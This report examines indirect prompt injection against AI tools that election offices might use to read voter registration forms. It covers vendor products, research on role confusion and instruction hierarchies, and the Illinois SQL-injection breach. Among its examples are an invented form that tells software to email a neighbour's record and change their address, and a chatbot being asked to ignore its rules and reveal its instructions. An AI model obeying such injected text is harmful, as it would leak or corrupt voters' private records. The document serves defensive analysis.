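# Prompt injection in AI tools that read voter registration forms and other outside documents

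## Voter registration forms, AI agents and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text and has been trained to follow instructions in ordinary language. The attacker puts instructions into the text the model receives, and the model may follow them as though they came from the person it is working for. The attacker needs a way to add text to the model's input but does not need programming skill.

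In nearly all of the United States, citizens must register before voting, and election offices cannot choose who sends them an application. How many offices pass these applications to an LLM is poorly documented, but when one does, the model receives whatever the sender wrote on the form.

### From the applicant to the voter roll

The voter roll is the official database of registered voters. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires every state except North Dakota, which does not register voters, to keep a single computerised statewide roll. Local officials still do much of the daily work. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* counts 6,461 election jurisdictions, most of them counties, cities and towns. The Commission, a federal agency, gathers election statistics and maintains a national registration form, which applicants can use alongside the states' own forms.

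The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voter Registration Application* is a short national form on which the applicant ticks boxes for citizenship and age, then writes a name, a home address, a mailing address if it differs, a date of birth, a telephone number (optional) and an identity number. The commission's *National Mail Voter Registration Form* (2025) page explains that people also use the form to report a new name or address or to register with a party, and that they sign it and mail it to a state or local office. Wyoming is an exception because its law does not permit registration by mail. The sender has little freedom with the tick boxes but can write any words that fit on the name and address lines.

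Someone other than the applicant often delivers the form. Parties and advocacy groups collect completed forms at registration drives and hand them in. They may also print the blank forms themselves. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *National Voter Registration Act FAQs*, states that accept the national form also accept copies on ordinary paper. A clerk therefore cannot tell from the paper who prepared the form. Motor vehicle offices take registration applications alongside driving licence applications and renewals, and some public assistance offices and other agencies also register voters. In states with automatic registration, an eligible person who deals with one of these agencies goes onto the roll, or has an existing entry updated, unless they decline.

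The identity number ties the application to a real person. The Help America Vote Act requires applicants to give their driving licence number or, if they have no current licence, the last four digits of their Social Security number. The state checks licence numbers against motor vehicle records, and the motor vehicle agency sends Social Security digits to the Social Security Administration for comparison. Someone who has neither number can still apply, and the state assigns them a number. States differ in what they do after a failed match. A successful match shows that the number, name and birth date belong to the same person, but not that this person sent the form.

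Someone then has to enter the details from a paper form into the roll, usually by typing. The Maine Secretary of State's *2025 Report on the Administration* (2025) says online and automatic registration eliminate the errors that can occur when municipal officials try to read handwriting. In Jefferson County, Kentucky, clerks used to type the same details twice, once into the state's system and again to index a scanned copy of the form in the county's archive. From 2015, capture software indexed the scans from printed barcodes, and scanning ran at about 4.5 times the old speed (Merrick, *Updated Voter Registration Card Scanning*). The archive already held over 2.5 million images. After officials review an application, the state has to tell the applicant the result, for example by mailing a registration card or a request for more documents.

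### Which channels carry paper, and how much

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission surveys every state, the District of Columbia and the territories after each federal general election. Its *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025) reported 103,512,313 registration transactions between the close of registration for the 2022 election and the close for the 2024 election. The table gives the larger named sources. The counts are the Commission's; the right-hand column describes usual practice, which varies by state and which the survey did not measure.

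| Source | Transactions | What the election office usually receives |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle offices, without automatic registration | 31,829,586 | An electronic record, in some places a paper form |
| Automatic registration programs | 26,099,956 | An electronic record |
| Online portals of election offices | 14,424,190 | Text that the applicant typed into labelled fields |
| Individual voters by mail, email or fax | 8,565,489 | Paper, a fax image or an email attachment |
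| In person at an election office | 6,209,202 | Paper, or details that a clerk types in |
| Polling places and voting sites | 2,246,241 | Paper, or details that a clerk types in |
| Registration drives | 2,104,177 | Mostly paper |

The Commission puts mail, email and fax at 8.5% of transactions, and the reported count is just under 8.6 million. Applying the percentage to the full total gives about 8.8 million, which is too high because the percentage excludes Alabama, Guam, North Dakota, Puerto Rico and West Virginia, which did not report the necessary data. These channels accounted for 44.3% of transactions in Connecticut and 27.5% in New York, but only 1% in Iowa. The figure for registration drives is probably low, because the Commission's percentage for them excludes 29 of the 56 states and territories, and Nebraska counts its drive forms under mail.

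These numbers count registration transactions, not forms. The draft questionnaire for the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 Election Administration and Voting Survey* defines a transaction as a unit of work on a voter's record, and one record can undergo several. In its *Public Comment on 2024 Election Administration and Voting Survey* (2026), the Center for Election Innovation & Research objected that this definition can include back-office list maintenance with no voter involved, and that states appeared to have interpreted it differently. The total of 103.5 million therefore probably overstates how many applications people sent. The figure for mail, email and fax should be less affected, because the questionnaire limits it to transactions that individual voters submitted.

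That line also combines paper forms with files. Under the instructions, offices include applications that voters completed on a screen and then either emailed or printed and mailed, so the survey doesn't show how many arrived as attachments. The difference matters somewhat for security because a file can contain text that a person looking at the page does not see. An online portal also takes in text from strangers, but the office can limit the length of each field and the characters it accepts.

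The Federal Post Card Application (FPCA) can arrive as an attachment. Members of the armed forces, their families and citizens abroad use it to register, request an absentee ballot and update their contact details, according to *Voter Registration and Absentee Ballot Request*, from the Defense Department's Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP). States differ on whether voters may email it. According to FVAP's *How Voters Can Submit Their FPCA* (2024), Florida, Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin accepted an emailed form as a ballot request from someone already registered but required a mailed one for a first registration. New York required a mailed copy after any email or fax. Texas required one after a fax but not after an email, so voters there could submit the form as an attachment alone.

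According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 57.4% of transactions were updates to existing registrations and 25.3% were new registrations. Software that handled all of these transactions would need to change the records of people already on the roll as well as add new people.

### Three kinds of form-reading system

A form-reading system is any software that turns a submitted form into data. These systems can look alike to a clerk but differ greatly in what a hostile form could make them do. Suppose a registered voter has moved across town and mails in a form with the new address.

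The simplest system uses optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of writing into text. A template records where each field is on the page, and the software copies the characters from each box into the matching column. It may misread a 7 as a 1, but words on the page cannot give it a new task. If the sender writes a sentence in the surname box, the sentence ends up in the surname column or a length check rejects it. Barcode indexing like Jefferson County's involves even less interpretation, since it takes its data from a code that the office printed.

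In the next design, an LLM extracts the fields. The office's software sends the model an image or transcript of the form and asks it to return the name, address and other values in a set order. All the text and images the model is working from at one time, whoever wrote them, make up its context. An LLM can often read an address that runs outside its box or a form with a word crossed out, which makes it useful to an office with many handwritten forms. But the context contains both the office's request and the sender's words, so an instruction on the form might lead the model to return an address that appears nowhere on the page or to report a signature where there is none. If the model handles one form at a time and the software only stores the answers for a clerk to check, the damage should be limited to that form's values. If the office sends forms in batches to save time, one sender's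 text shares a context with other people's applications and could affect those too.

An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools, which are functions it can call to search, send or change things, such as a database lookup, an email or a record update. For the voter who has moved, an agent might look up the existing record, compare the birth dates, write in the new address and send the confirmation notice. It works in a loop in which the model writes a call in a format that the surrounding software recognises, the software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model produces the next step. Partway through the job, the context therefore contains both the sender's form and private data from the roll, and the model can send messages out and edit records. An LLM that only extracts fields cannot take either action, even if a form misleads it.

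Products commonly combine these parts by running OCR first and passing the transcript to an LLM. The OCR step gives no protection against prompt injection, because it transcribes an instruction just as it would a street name. An office needs to know whether a language model receives the applicant's text and which tools, if any, that model can call, and it can't learn this from the word "AI" in a product description.

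### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the AI system directly. For example, a visitor to an election office's website might tell the chatbot to ignore its rules and reveal the instructions the office gave it.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an AI system will read while working for someone else. These are called injected instructions, whether or not a human reader can see them. A voter registration form can carry them. The sender needs no account with the election office or access to its network, and may not know what software the office runs. A clerk can expose the software to the attack just by using it to process the mail as usual. The attack can succeed because a model cannot reliably distinguish the office's instructions from the form's contents.

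A leak could expose birth dates, identity numbers, contact details or confidential addresses from the voter roll to someone with no right to see them. Adding, changing or removing records could send a properly registered voter's ballot to the wrong address or leave the voter with no registration on file at the polling place.

Voter registration databases were targets before LLMs were in wide use. The Congressional Research Service's *Voter Registration* refers to evidence that foreign actors accessed, or tried to access, registration systems in some states before the 2016 election. An attacker using prompt injection does not need to break into the system, because they try to steer the office's own software, which already has access to the roll.

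Writers on AI security sometimes use "jailbreaking" to mean prompt injection, and direct injection overlaps with it. A jailbreak is an attempt by a model's user to get output that the developer has forbidden, such as directions for making a weapon. Indirect injection harms the user, and the action it causes may be ordinary. For example, an election office may have bought a system to update addresses, but a stranger's injected instruction can determine which address the system enters. A model that reliably refused every dangerous request could still make that update.

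Malware in a file is code that runs because of a weakness in the program that opens the file or because somebody allows it to run. Antivirus software looks for such code. An injected instruction, by contrast, is ordinary prose that has no effect on a computer unless an LLM reads it. It can arrive on a sheet of paper, which contains no code for antivirus software to find.

Prompt injection differs from lying on a form. If an applicant gives a false address, a clerk and an LLM would both record it as the applicant's claim. Offices dealt with false statements long before AI, by comparing records and with the help of criminal law (falsely claiming citizenship in order to register is a federal offence). An injected instruction need not claim anything about the applicant. It is meant to change what the software does next, possibly to the record of a voter who never sent in a form. The two can overlap,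 as when a form contains an instruction for an LLM to report that an identity number has passed its check. A clerk would see the same line only as a strange remark in the wrong place.

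## How far election offices use AI to read documents

About one in six local election officials in the United States reports using AI, mainly for writing and graphics. But companies already sell software that reads registration forms, and one markets AI agents for this work.

### What local officials report

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked local election officials about AI in 2024, 2025 and 2026. For its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), it emailed invitations to 8,760 officials, and 834 completed the online questionnaire between 27 January and 26 February. Its *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025) received responses from 858 officials between 15 April and 17 May. The table compares the results from all three years.

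| Share of local election officials | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in their work | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| Want government guidance on using AI in elections | 31% | 40% | 46% |
| Say AI vendors have approached them | No figure given | 15% | 19% |

The Brennan Center reports a margin of error of plus or minus three percentage points for each full sample, so chance is unlikely to explain a doubling in AI use within a year. Some or all of the much smaller rise in approaches by vendors, from 15% to 19%, could be due to chance.

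The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) lists drafting social media content and press releases and creating graphics as the most common uses of AI. Staff normally supply the material for these tasks, so outsiders have few chances to insert instructions. Only 19% of officials said they did not want government guidance on AI, and 63% were concerned that AI would make their jobs harder or more dangerous.

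Fewer than one in ten of the invited officials replied. The Brennan Center weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction, but this cannot correct the result if officials who use AI were more likely to answer than those who don't, or less likely. The 16% is also a share of officials. Most jurisdictions are small and a few large counties handle many applications, so the share of applications handled by offices that use AI could be well above or below 16%. The survey did not cover state election offices, which often choose the software that local staff use.

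The answers also depend on what each official counts as AI. In a 2023 brief, the Brennan Center itself described AI as an umbrella term for many kinds of computer system. When Jefferson County, Kentucky, adopted its barcode-reading capture software, the county clerk wrote that it would let the office "intelligently scan documents". An official with similar software could reasonably answer yes or no.

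Some officials may not know that a product they use contains AI. *Learning Curve*, a newsletter from Arizona State University's AI & Elections Clinic, describes Microsoft Office and Google Workspace as "quietly adding AI features". An email program's AI assistant might summarise an attached registration application, and the clerk who opened the message might not think of this as using AI on registrations. A contractor that types in forms for a county could use an LLM without the county's staff knowing. The Brennan Center's written summaries name only the most common uses of AI, so they would not show whether a handful of offices already use it to read forms.

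### Uses that offices have described

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026) contains five case studies from election offices. Staff used AI to draft a year's social media posts, assign poll workers to shifts, forecast turnout from earlier primaries, turn meeting recordings into minutes, and rewrite manuals as training material for specific poll worker jobs. None involved a form from the public, and the guide tells offices never to put individual voter registration information into AI.

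Drafting meeting minutes comes closest to being a use exposed to prompt injection. If members of the public speak at an open meeting, their words enter the transcript that the AI summarises. A remark aimed at the software could distort the draft minutes, but the software in the case study was used only to draft minutes, and staff checked the motions it listed.

Several offices use AI to answer questions. *EVA*, a slide presentation from the National Association of Secretaries of State, describes Eva, an assistant that Ohio provides to its election officials. Eva draws only on official election materials and has no access to the open internet. It makes no decisions, and officials must verify its answers. To inject an instruction into Eva's sources, someone would have to change the official materials. An instruction on a form mailed to an Ohio election office would not reach Eva, because Eva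 does not read forms.

Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, expanded a chatbot before the November 2026 midterms, according to StateScoop's *Arizona secretary of state expands AI chatbot ahead of midterm elections*. The chatbot provides information outside office hours, which does not require it to read registration forms.

Ten North Carolina counties tried automated signature checking on absentee ballots in 2024, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model*. The software failed to match about 11% of the signatures, and human reviewers approved most of those. The trial did not affect whether any ballot counted. Signature checkers typically compare images of handwriting, and a program that only does this cannot follow a written instruction.

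### A published design for reading registration forms

Microsoft has encouraged election offices to try AI on paperwork. At the NASS conference in August 2025, two of its staff presented *AI for Elections Accelerator* (Masterson and Chumley, 2025), which listed "Assisting with Paper Processing" among the ways AI could support election offices but did not describe how it would work. They also presented a tool that finds personal details in PDF and Word files so that an office can remove them before releasing the files. Such files might include letters from the public, so this tool could also read text from strangers. Masterson and Chumley advised against using AI where people would find it hard to check the results or intervene.

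The two also pointed officials to a library of prompts, which are the written requests that an office gives a model. Arizona State University's Mechanics of Democracy Laboratory publishes a library of this kind, which it built with Microsoft and other partners. An entry in the Mechanics of Democracy Laboratory's *AI Prompt Library* sets out a way to read a voter registration form with Power Automate, a Microsoft product that links software steps into a sequence called a flow. The flow has five steps:

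1. **Receive the form.** Another program, such as a web page where a clerk uploads a scan, sends the file to the flow in a web request.
2. **Convert it.** The file arrives in base64, a way of writing any file as ordinary characters so that it can travel inside a request. The flow turns it back into a PDF.
3. **Process the document.** This step presumably finds the fields on the form and copies out their values. The library gives only its name, "Process Documents".
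4. **Sort three of the values.** An AI model matches the applicant's state, party and name suffix (such as "Jr.") to fixed lists.
5. **Return the result.** The flow sends the values back to the program that supplied the form.

The library prints the prompt for the fourth step. The model receives one value and a list of categories, and must answer with the exact text of one category or with nothing. If an applicant writes "N. Carolina", the model should return "NC". When a value does not clearly fit, the prompt allows either the closest category or an empty answer, but gives no rule for choosing between them. This could produce mistakes even without an attack. For example, a California applicant who writes "independent" to mean no party could be matched to the American Independent Party.

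Fixed categories limit what an attacker can do, because the worst valid answer is a wrong entry from the list. In this flow, though, the only stated restriction on the answer is the wording of the prompt. The library does not describe a later check that the answer is on the list, so an office would need to add one.

Names, addresses and birth dates do not go through the sorting step. An injected instruction could change them only if the document-processing step uses an LLM rather than OCR alone. An office that wanted to adopt the flow would have to find out which it uses.

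The flow does not search the voter roll, change records or send messages to voters. It returns its values to the calling program, and the risk after that depends on what the program does with them. The laboratory suggests combining the flow with manual input to make sure the data are correct. Staff may catch errors if they compare each value with the form before saving it, but if the calling program saves the values automatically, errors enter the roll without review.

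### What companies sell

Much of the available software is older than LLMs or does not need them. Vista Solutions Group (2023) told election officials that manual data entry produces error rates of 1% to 4%, and proposed using scanning and OCR to move details from registration forms into a database. The election vendor ES&S (2025) promotes automated data entry as a way to keep voter rolls accurate. An office could buy either kind of automation without using a language model to read the forms.

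*Election Management Software With AI Agents Drawing the Human Decision Line*, by the software company Datagrid, markets agents that are more exposed to prompt injection. They read applications in whatever format an office receives them, and can then query motor vehicle, Social Security and address records and pass any mismatch to a staff member. Other Datagrid agents look for duplicate voter records, or track absentee ballots and notify voters when an office accepts their ballots.

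Datagrid says that officials make every eligibility decision and every change to a record, and that connections to government databases need separate authorisation and security review. These limits would make it harder for a hostile form to change the roll directly, if an office configured the product that way. The intake agent would still read a stranger's text while it had access to other people's records. The ballot-tracking agent also sends messages out of the office, so it could leak private records if it can read them.

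Datagrid's advice to buyers covers mistakes, biased matching rules, audit logs and contracts, but not injected instructions. Its checklist repeats the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's rule against putting personally identifiable information in a prompt. That rule is hard to reconcile with an agent that reads registration applications, which consist mostly of such information. A buyer would need Datagrid to explain how its product meets the rule.

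### A warning about agents that read outside documents

*Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026*, published on 12 February 2026, warns officials about AI products marketed to election offices. CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates what AI can do, wrote the article jointly with ASU's Mechanics of Democracy Laboratory and The Elections Group, a consultancy. According to the article, vendors market these products for jobs ranging from reading registration forms to checking voters' eligibility across sets of records.

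According to the article, most of these products use traditional machine learning, meaning software that has learned a fixed task such as recognising characters. Some vendors, however, offer agents that make decisions as they process paperwork. The article warns that documents from outside the office could contain hidden instructions for such an agent to steal voter information. It advises "extreme caution" before letting AI tools reach other systems and change data.

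The article is good evidence that vendors are offering AI agents to election offices, but weaker evidence that offices use them. The Elections Group and the ASU laboratory both work with election officials, so they are well placed to hear what vendors are offering. However, the article names no election vendor and does not estimate how many offices have bought an agent. It also reports no case in which an injected instruction affected an election office.

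The article also warns that employees may use their own AI tools if their office does not provide a secure one. A clerk with a stack of hard-to-read forms could upload them to a personal chatbot account, and the office would have no record of it.

### The search for a named office

A limited search of public sources found no named election office that uses an LLM to read registration forms. Some offices may still do so, because counties buy software under thousands of separate contracts, and a few searches could easily miss one, or a trial that an office never announced.

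Datagrid, a company that wants to sell AI systems for elections, quotes an assessment by the National Conference of State Legislatures that "very few systems have been deployed specifically for elections". The conference does research for state lawmakers and has looked at AI in election offices. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission thanks it for research behind the five case studies and for convening a group of officials. Searches did not turn up the assessment itself, so the quotation is second-hand. There is some reason to believe it, though, because it hardly helps Datagrid sell such systems.

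Georgia is the closest to a named example of election offices using AI to read documents. Smith (2025), in *Empowering Public Sector Innovation*, credits form recognition, signature verification and text extraction with reducing bottlenecks in the state's elections. Smith has an interest in the claim because he is a vice president of MTX Group, the company that installed Georgia's voter registration system. He does not say which forms the software read or whether it included an LLM, and all three technologies existed before LLMs came into wide use.

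The Georgia Secretary of State's *Developing and Launching a New Voter Registration System* (2023) describes the system without mentioning AI, but it predates Smith's paper by two years, so the state could have added form recognition later. The presentation also indicates how much data an agent with access to a whole state's roll could reach. Georgia held about 12 million voter records, of which 9,923,489 contained a full driving licence number and 11,313,921 contained all or part of a Social Security number. About 4 million of the records were cancelled registrations. At least 1.9 million of these must still have contained a licence number, because only about 8 million records were not cancelled. A leak could therefore expose people who had died, moved away or otherwise left the roll, as well as current voters.

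## Why a document can redirect the AI that reads it

A registration form can redirect an AI agent if four things are true:

1. The office's instructions and the applicant's text enter one context.
2. The model has no enforced boundary between them.
3. Training has made the model likely to follow text that looks like an instruction.
4. The model's output can trigger tools.

Some of these premises have stronger evidence than others. An office controls whether the last one holds, because it chooses which tools to connect.

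### One context for the office and the applicant

An agent's context starts with its developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. Each time the agent calls a tool, the result is added to the context. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets out this loop formally and describes it as the conventional design. When the agent opens a scanned voter registration form, whatever the applicant wrote is added too.

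An applicant's words stay in the model's context after it reads a form, so the model processes an injected instruction again at each later step. When Wen and colleagues tested undefended agents on four-step tasks, injected instructions that arrived in the first round succeeded about four times as often as those that arrived in the second. An AI agent that processed a stack of voter registration forms in one session could still have the first applicant's words in its context when it reached the last form.

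The first premise describes the usual way to build an agent, but developers can use other designs. AgentSys, for example, opens outside material in separate contexts and passes only values in a fixed format back to the main agent. A buyer can ask whether a given product is built the usual way.

### No enforced boundary

An LLM receives its context as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers use tags to label parts of the sequence as standing instructions, a user's request or the output of a tool. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these labels are useful engineering practice but do not create a hard security boundary.

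In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the tags affect a model's internal processing. They trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which tag a piece of text carries. The training text was identical under every tag, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag itself. The researchers then placed user messages from 200 real conversations under the tag for tool output. The probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. The models apparently inferred the author from how the text was written.

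This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the injected commands that registered least as user text succeeded 2% of the time, while those that registered most succeeded 70% of the time. The probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models might keep better track of the labels.

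Researchers have also tried to state the problem mathematically. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of the separation, and a way to estimate it without access to a model's internal workings. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent trusted and untrusted text in the same way and have no enforced separation. The proof combines three results:

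- A model cannot reliably recover the origin of a piece of text from a representation that all sources share.
- Untrusted text enters the same computations that determine what the model does next.
- Finite training cannot guarantee the same response to every possible wording of an instruction.

Even if the proof is correct, it rules out only perfect prevention. It would still hold if injected instructions could redirect a model only once in a million forms, so an office cannot use it to estimate how large its risk is.

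### Training to follow instructions, and training to rank them

LLMs are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that they may follow any instruction that reaches them, whoever wrote it. He adds that a model does not respond the same way every time, so a defence that passes a few tests may still fail.

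A model is not likely to follow an injected command if that kind of attack appeared in its training. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injected command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed it in at most 2% of runs. A less familiar kind of attack succeeded in 56% to 70% of runs. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised known attacks rather than learned to recognise where text came from.

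Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can try many times. If each hostile form had an independent 1% chance of working, 100 forms would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But an attacker who mails the forms learns little from the office about why an attempt failed, and each extra form gives a clerk another chance to notice something odd.

Developers can also train a model to rank its sources and obey the most trusted one when instructions conflict. OpenAI published a version of this method, called an instruction hierarchy, in 2024. It trains the model to consider whether a lower-ranked instruction supports or conflicts with the goals of a higher-ranked one. It does not make the model refuse every instruction in untrusted text, because some are harmless (Willison, 2024).

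OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced a newer dataset for training models to prioritize some instructions over others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, the dataset ranks system rules first, then the developer's settings, the user's requests and finally tool outputs. Simple scripts grade the model's answers, whereas the 2024 version used other LLMs as judges. A registration form that an agent opened with a tool would rank lowest.

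Such training can make attacks less likely to succeed, but a ranking helps only if the model attributes each piece of text to the right source, and the probe results suggest that models often do not. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) also reports some tests in which models reversed the ranking. The paper tentatively suggests that models learn to rely on tool output because it is usually correct in training examples. An election office wants some of this reliance, since its software has to take the applicant's new address from the form.

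Ranking also does little when the injected instruction seems to fit the office's request. Suppose the office tells an agent to update addresses from incoming forms, and a sentence on one form gives an address for a different voter. The agent's instructions permit address changes, so the model may detect no conflict for the ranking to resolve. The office would have to state that a form may change only the record of the person who signed it.

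An office can write such rules into the prompt without retraining the model. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests a general ranking of sources and a tailored version that also names the authoritative sources for each setting. The tailored version was written for the benchmark, and according to the paper, the results may overstate how well this kind of prompting works elsewhere.

Training a model to distrust suspicious requests also has a drawback. Ye and colleagues note that a model trained to treat every upload as a possible theft would also resist legitimate uploads. In an election office, a model that treated every address change as suspicious would leave more work for the staff it was meant to help.

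### SQL injection and the Illinois breach

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query most databases. A badly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command. The database interprets the combined text as one command, so a visitor who types SQL where the program expects a name can change what the database does.

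Attackers used this method against Illinois's voter registration database in 2016. According to the Illinois State Board of Elections' *Illinois Voter Registration System Database Breach Report*, the malicious queries began on 23 June and came through the web page where people checked the status of an online application. Traffic was light at first, and staff noticed nothing until 12 July, when processor use on the database server rose to 100%. Programmers changed the code that day, and the board took the website and database offline the next day. Both were fully working again on 28 July.

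Capitol Fax's *"Foreign" hack attack on state voter registration site* (2016) reprinted a message in which the board said the attackers had used a weakness in a public page rather than coming through its firewalls. A registration form is similar because the office has to accept text from strangers to do its job.

The board found that the attackers had accessed about 90,000 registration records, and it contacted nearly 76,000 voters. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on Russian activity in the 2016 election puts the number of records at up to 200,000. It cites an August 2016 newspaper headline with that number, so the board's later count is probably more reliable. The stolen records included names, addresses, dates of birth, partial Social Security numbers, and driving licence or state identity numbers.

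The Committee says the attackers were in a position to delete or change voter data but knows of no evidence that they did. It did not analyse the server logs itself. In Sandvoss (2019), *Testimony before the House Committee on Homeland Security*, the Illinois board's executive director attributed the attack to Russian operatives and said the board had found no sign that they targeted particular voters. In another state, which the Senate Intelligence Committee calls State 10, the state's firewall blocked 1,500 SQL injection attempts made from one internet address across all the fields of a site.

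Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the visitor's value and supplies the value separately, so the value can't change what the command does. The database can only store the value or compare it with other values, whatever characters it contains. If someone types an SQL command into a surname field, the database searches for a voter with that text as a surname and finds no match.

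In December 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, argues that LLMs have no equivalent of the parameterised query. In a database, a parameterised query separates the instructions the engine carries out from the data it stores or uses in a query. An LLM only predicts the next token, whether the earlier tokens came from the election office or the applicant. Training, filters and labels are attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

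The problem is harder because the office needs the model to follow some of the instructions on a form. A database can store a surname without interpreting it, but an LLM has to interpret a form to be useful. An applicant who writes "same as above" in the mailing address box has given a small instruction, and the office wants the software to follow it. If the model ignored every instruction on the form, it would make errors on honest applications.

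David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to reconsider using an LLM where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. His judgement is about current models, and researchers are working on designs that would enforce a separation between instructions and data, including context regions whose contents cannot act as instructions. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* compares the situation to buffer overflows, a class of software flaw that took decades of layered defences and safer programming languages to contain. An office buying an LLM product now can't assume that the product enforces this separation.

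Parameterised queries are still necessary. If an LLM extracts a surname from a form and another program pastes it into a database command, the form could carry an SQL injection as well as a prompt injection.

### The confused deputy

The fourth premise holds for any agent by definition. The surrounding software normally runs any tool call that the agent has permission to make. It does not determine whether the clerk's request or the applicant's form led to the call. Ordinary access controls then let the call through to the voter roll because it is a valid request from an authorised account.

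Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has authority that an outsider lacks, and the outsider tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. The Illinois status page was a confused deputy because it had a connection to the registration database, which members of the public had no right to search.

David C says that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but describes LLMs as "inherently confusable". He recommends limiting what a tricked model can do. One rule he cites is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent handling a stranger's form could not look up other voters' licence numbers or edit their records, because the stranger is not allowed to.

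### The conditions for a leak and for an alteration

An injected instruction can leak private data only if the AI tool reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send data outside the office. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An office can prevent such a leak by removing any one of the three.

The ways private data can leave a system can be hard to recognise. Besides email, Willison lists any tool that makes a web request, including one that only loads an image or offers a link for a user to click. Election offices also send out information routinely, such as in letters to applicants. If an agent drafts a letter that includes another voter's date of birth, the office will disclose it by posting the letter.

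An alteration requires untrusted text and either write access or a person who acts on the output. An agent that works inside the office's network, with no email or internet access, can still enter a wrong address. Removing an agent's email tool would therefore protect against a leak but not against an alteration.

Wen and colleagues distinguish two effects of an injected instruction. It can make the agent call a tool that the task did not require, such as one that cancels a registration during an address change. It can also leave the choice of tool unchanged but corrupt the values passed to it. For example, the agent might make an ordinary address update with the wrong address, and a log that records only tool names would look normal.

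Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop someone from lying on a form. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that false data may reach a tool even if the agent follows no outside instructions.

Outside text can also influence a decision through the person making it, by leading the assistant to give them persuasive, personal reasons for a choice that an outsider selected. This matters for products whose vendors promise that staff make every final decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied an outside provider that could write only content about its own product and had no access to the user's private information and no extra permissions. Its text led the assistant to use what it already knew about the user to argue for that product, and the share of cases in which the user approved it rose by as much as 77.4 percentage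 points. LLMs simulated all the users and the tasks were made up, so the size of the effect on election clerks is unknown.

### One form in three systems

In this invented example, an office receives an application in the name of a new resident. Besides filling in the usual entries, the sender has added a sentence asking any software that reads the form to find a particular neighbour's record, email the record to an outside address, and change the neighbour's street address. Nobody looks at the form first, and the model tries to comply.

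**System A extracts fields and has no tools.** It processes one form at a time and returns the values to the office's software. The neighbour's record is not in its context, and it cannot search, send or update anything, so at worst it returns wrong values for this application. The sender usually gains little from that, because they could have written false values on the form themselves. They could gain more when the office asks the model to judge something, such as whether the form is signed, because a false "yes" could get an unsigned application past a clerk who trusts the result.

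**System B can search the voter roll and send email.** It meets all three conditions for a leak. The model can look up the neighbour's record and email it out, and it could send many other records if the search tool returns long lists. B cannot edit the roll, but it could tell a clerk that the neighbour has moved, and the clerk might make the change. It could also email the neighbour a false notice from the office's own account.

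**System C can look up and update records but cannot send messages.** It can change the neighbour's address, and the roll would show a routine edit by an authorised program. Many offices send a notice after an address change. If other software does this automatically, the notice and any personal details printed on it may go to the address the attacker chose. With an email tool, C could leak everything that B can. A designer can limit the damage by restricting how many records and fields the update tool can reach.

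| System | What can leak | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| A: extractor without tools | Nothing from the voter roll | The values taken from this form, if software saves them or a clerk accepts them |
| B: assistant with search and email | Any record that the search tool can return | Nothing directly, but a clerk may act on a false report |
| C: agent that can update records | Nothing directly, but an automatic notice may carry details to a new address | Any record and field that the update tool can reach |

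The table assumes the office gives System A a fresh context for each form. If A handled forms in batches and mixed up their details, those details would leave the office only if a later step sent them out, for example in a letter to the applicant.

### When a clerk and a program see different content

A clerk who opens a file before the software processes it may still miss an injected instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV looks ordinary to the recruiter but contains hidden text telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

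This is possible because a document file can contain more than a picture of a page, including stored text, images, comments, descriptive properties and instructions for drawing the page. A viewing program uses these parts to produce what appears on the screen. Another program may extract the stored text without drawing the page, and that text may not match what the screen shows. Some differences are useful and innocent, such as the hidden layer of text that makes a scanned page searchable. Even when a person and a model receive the same picture, they may pick out different details.

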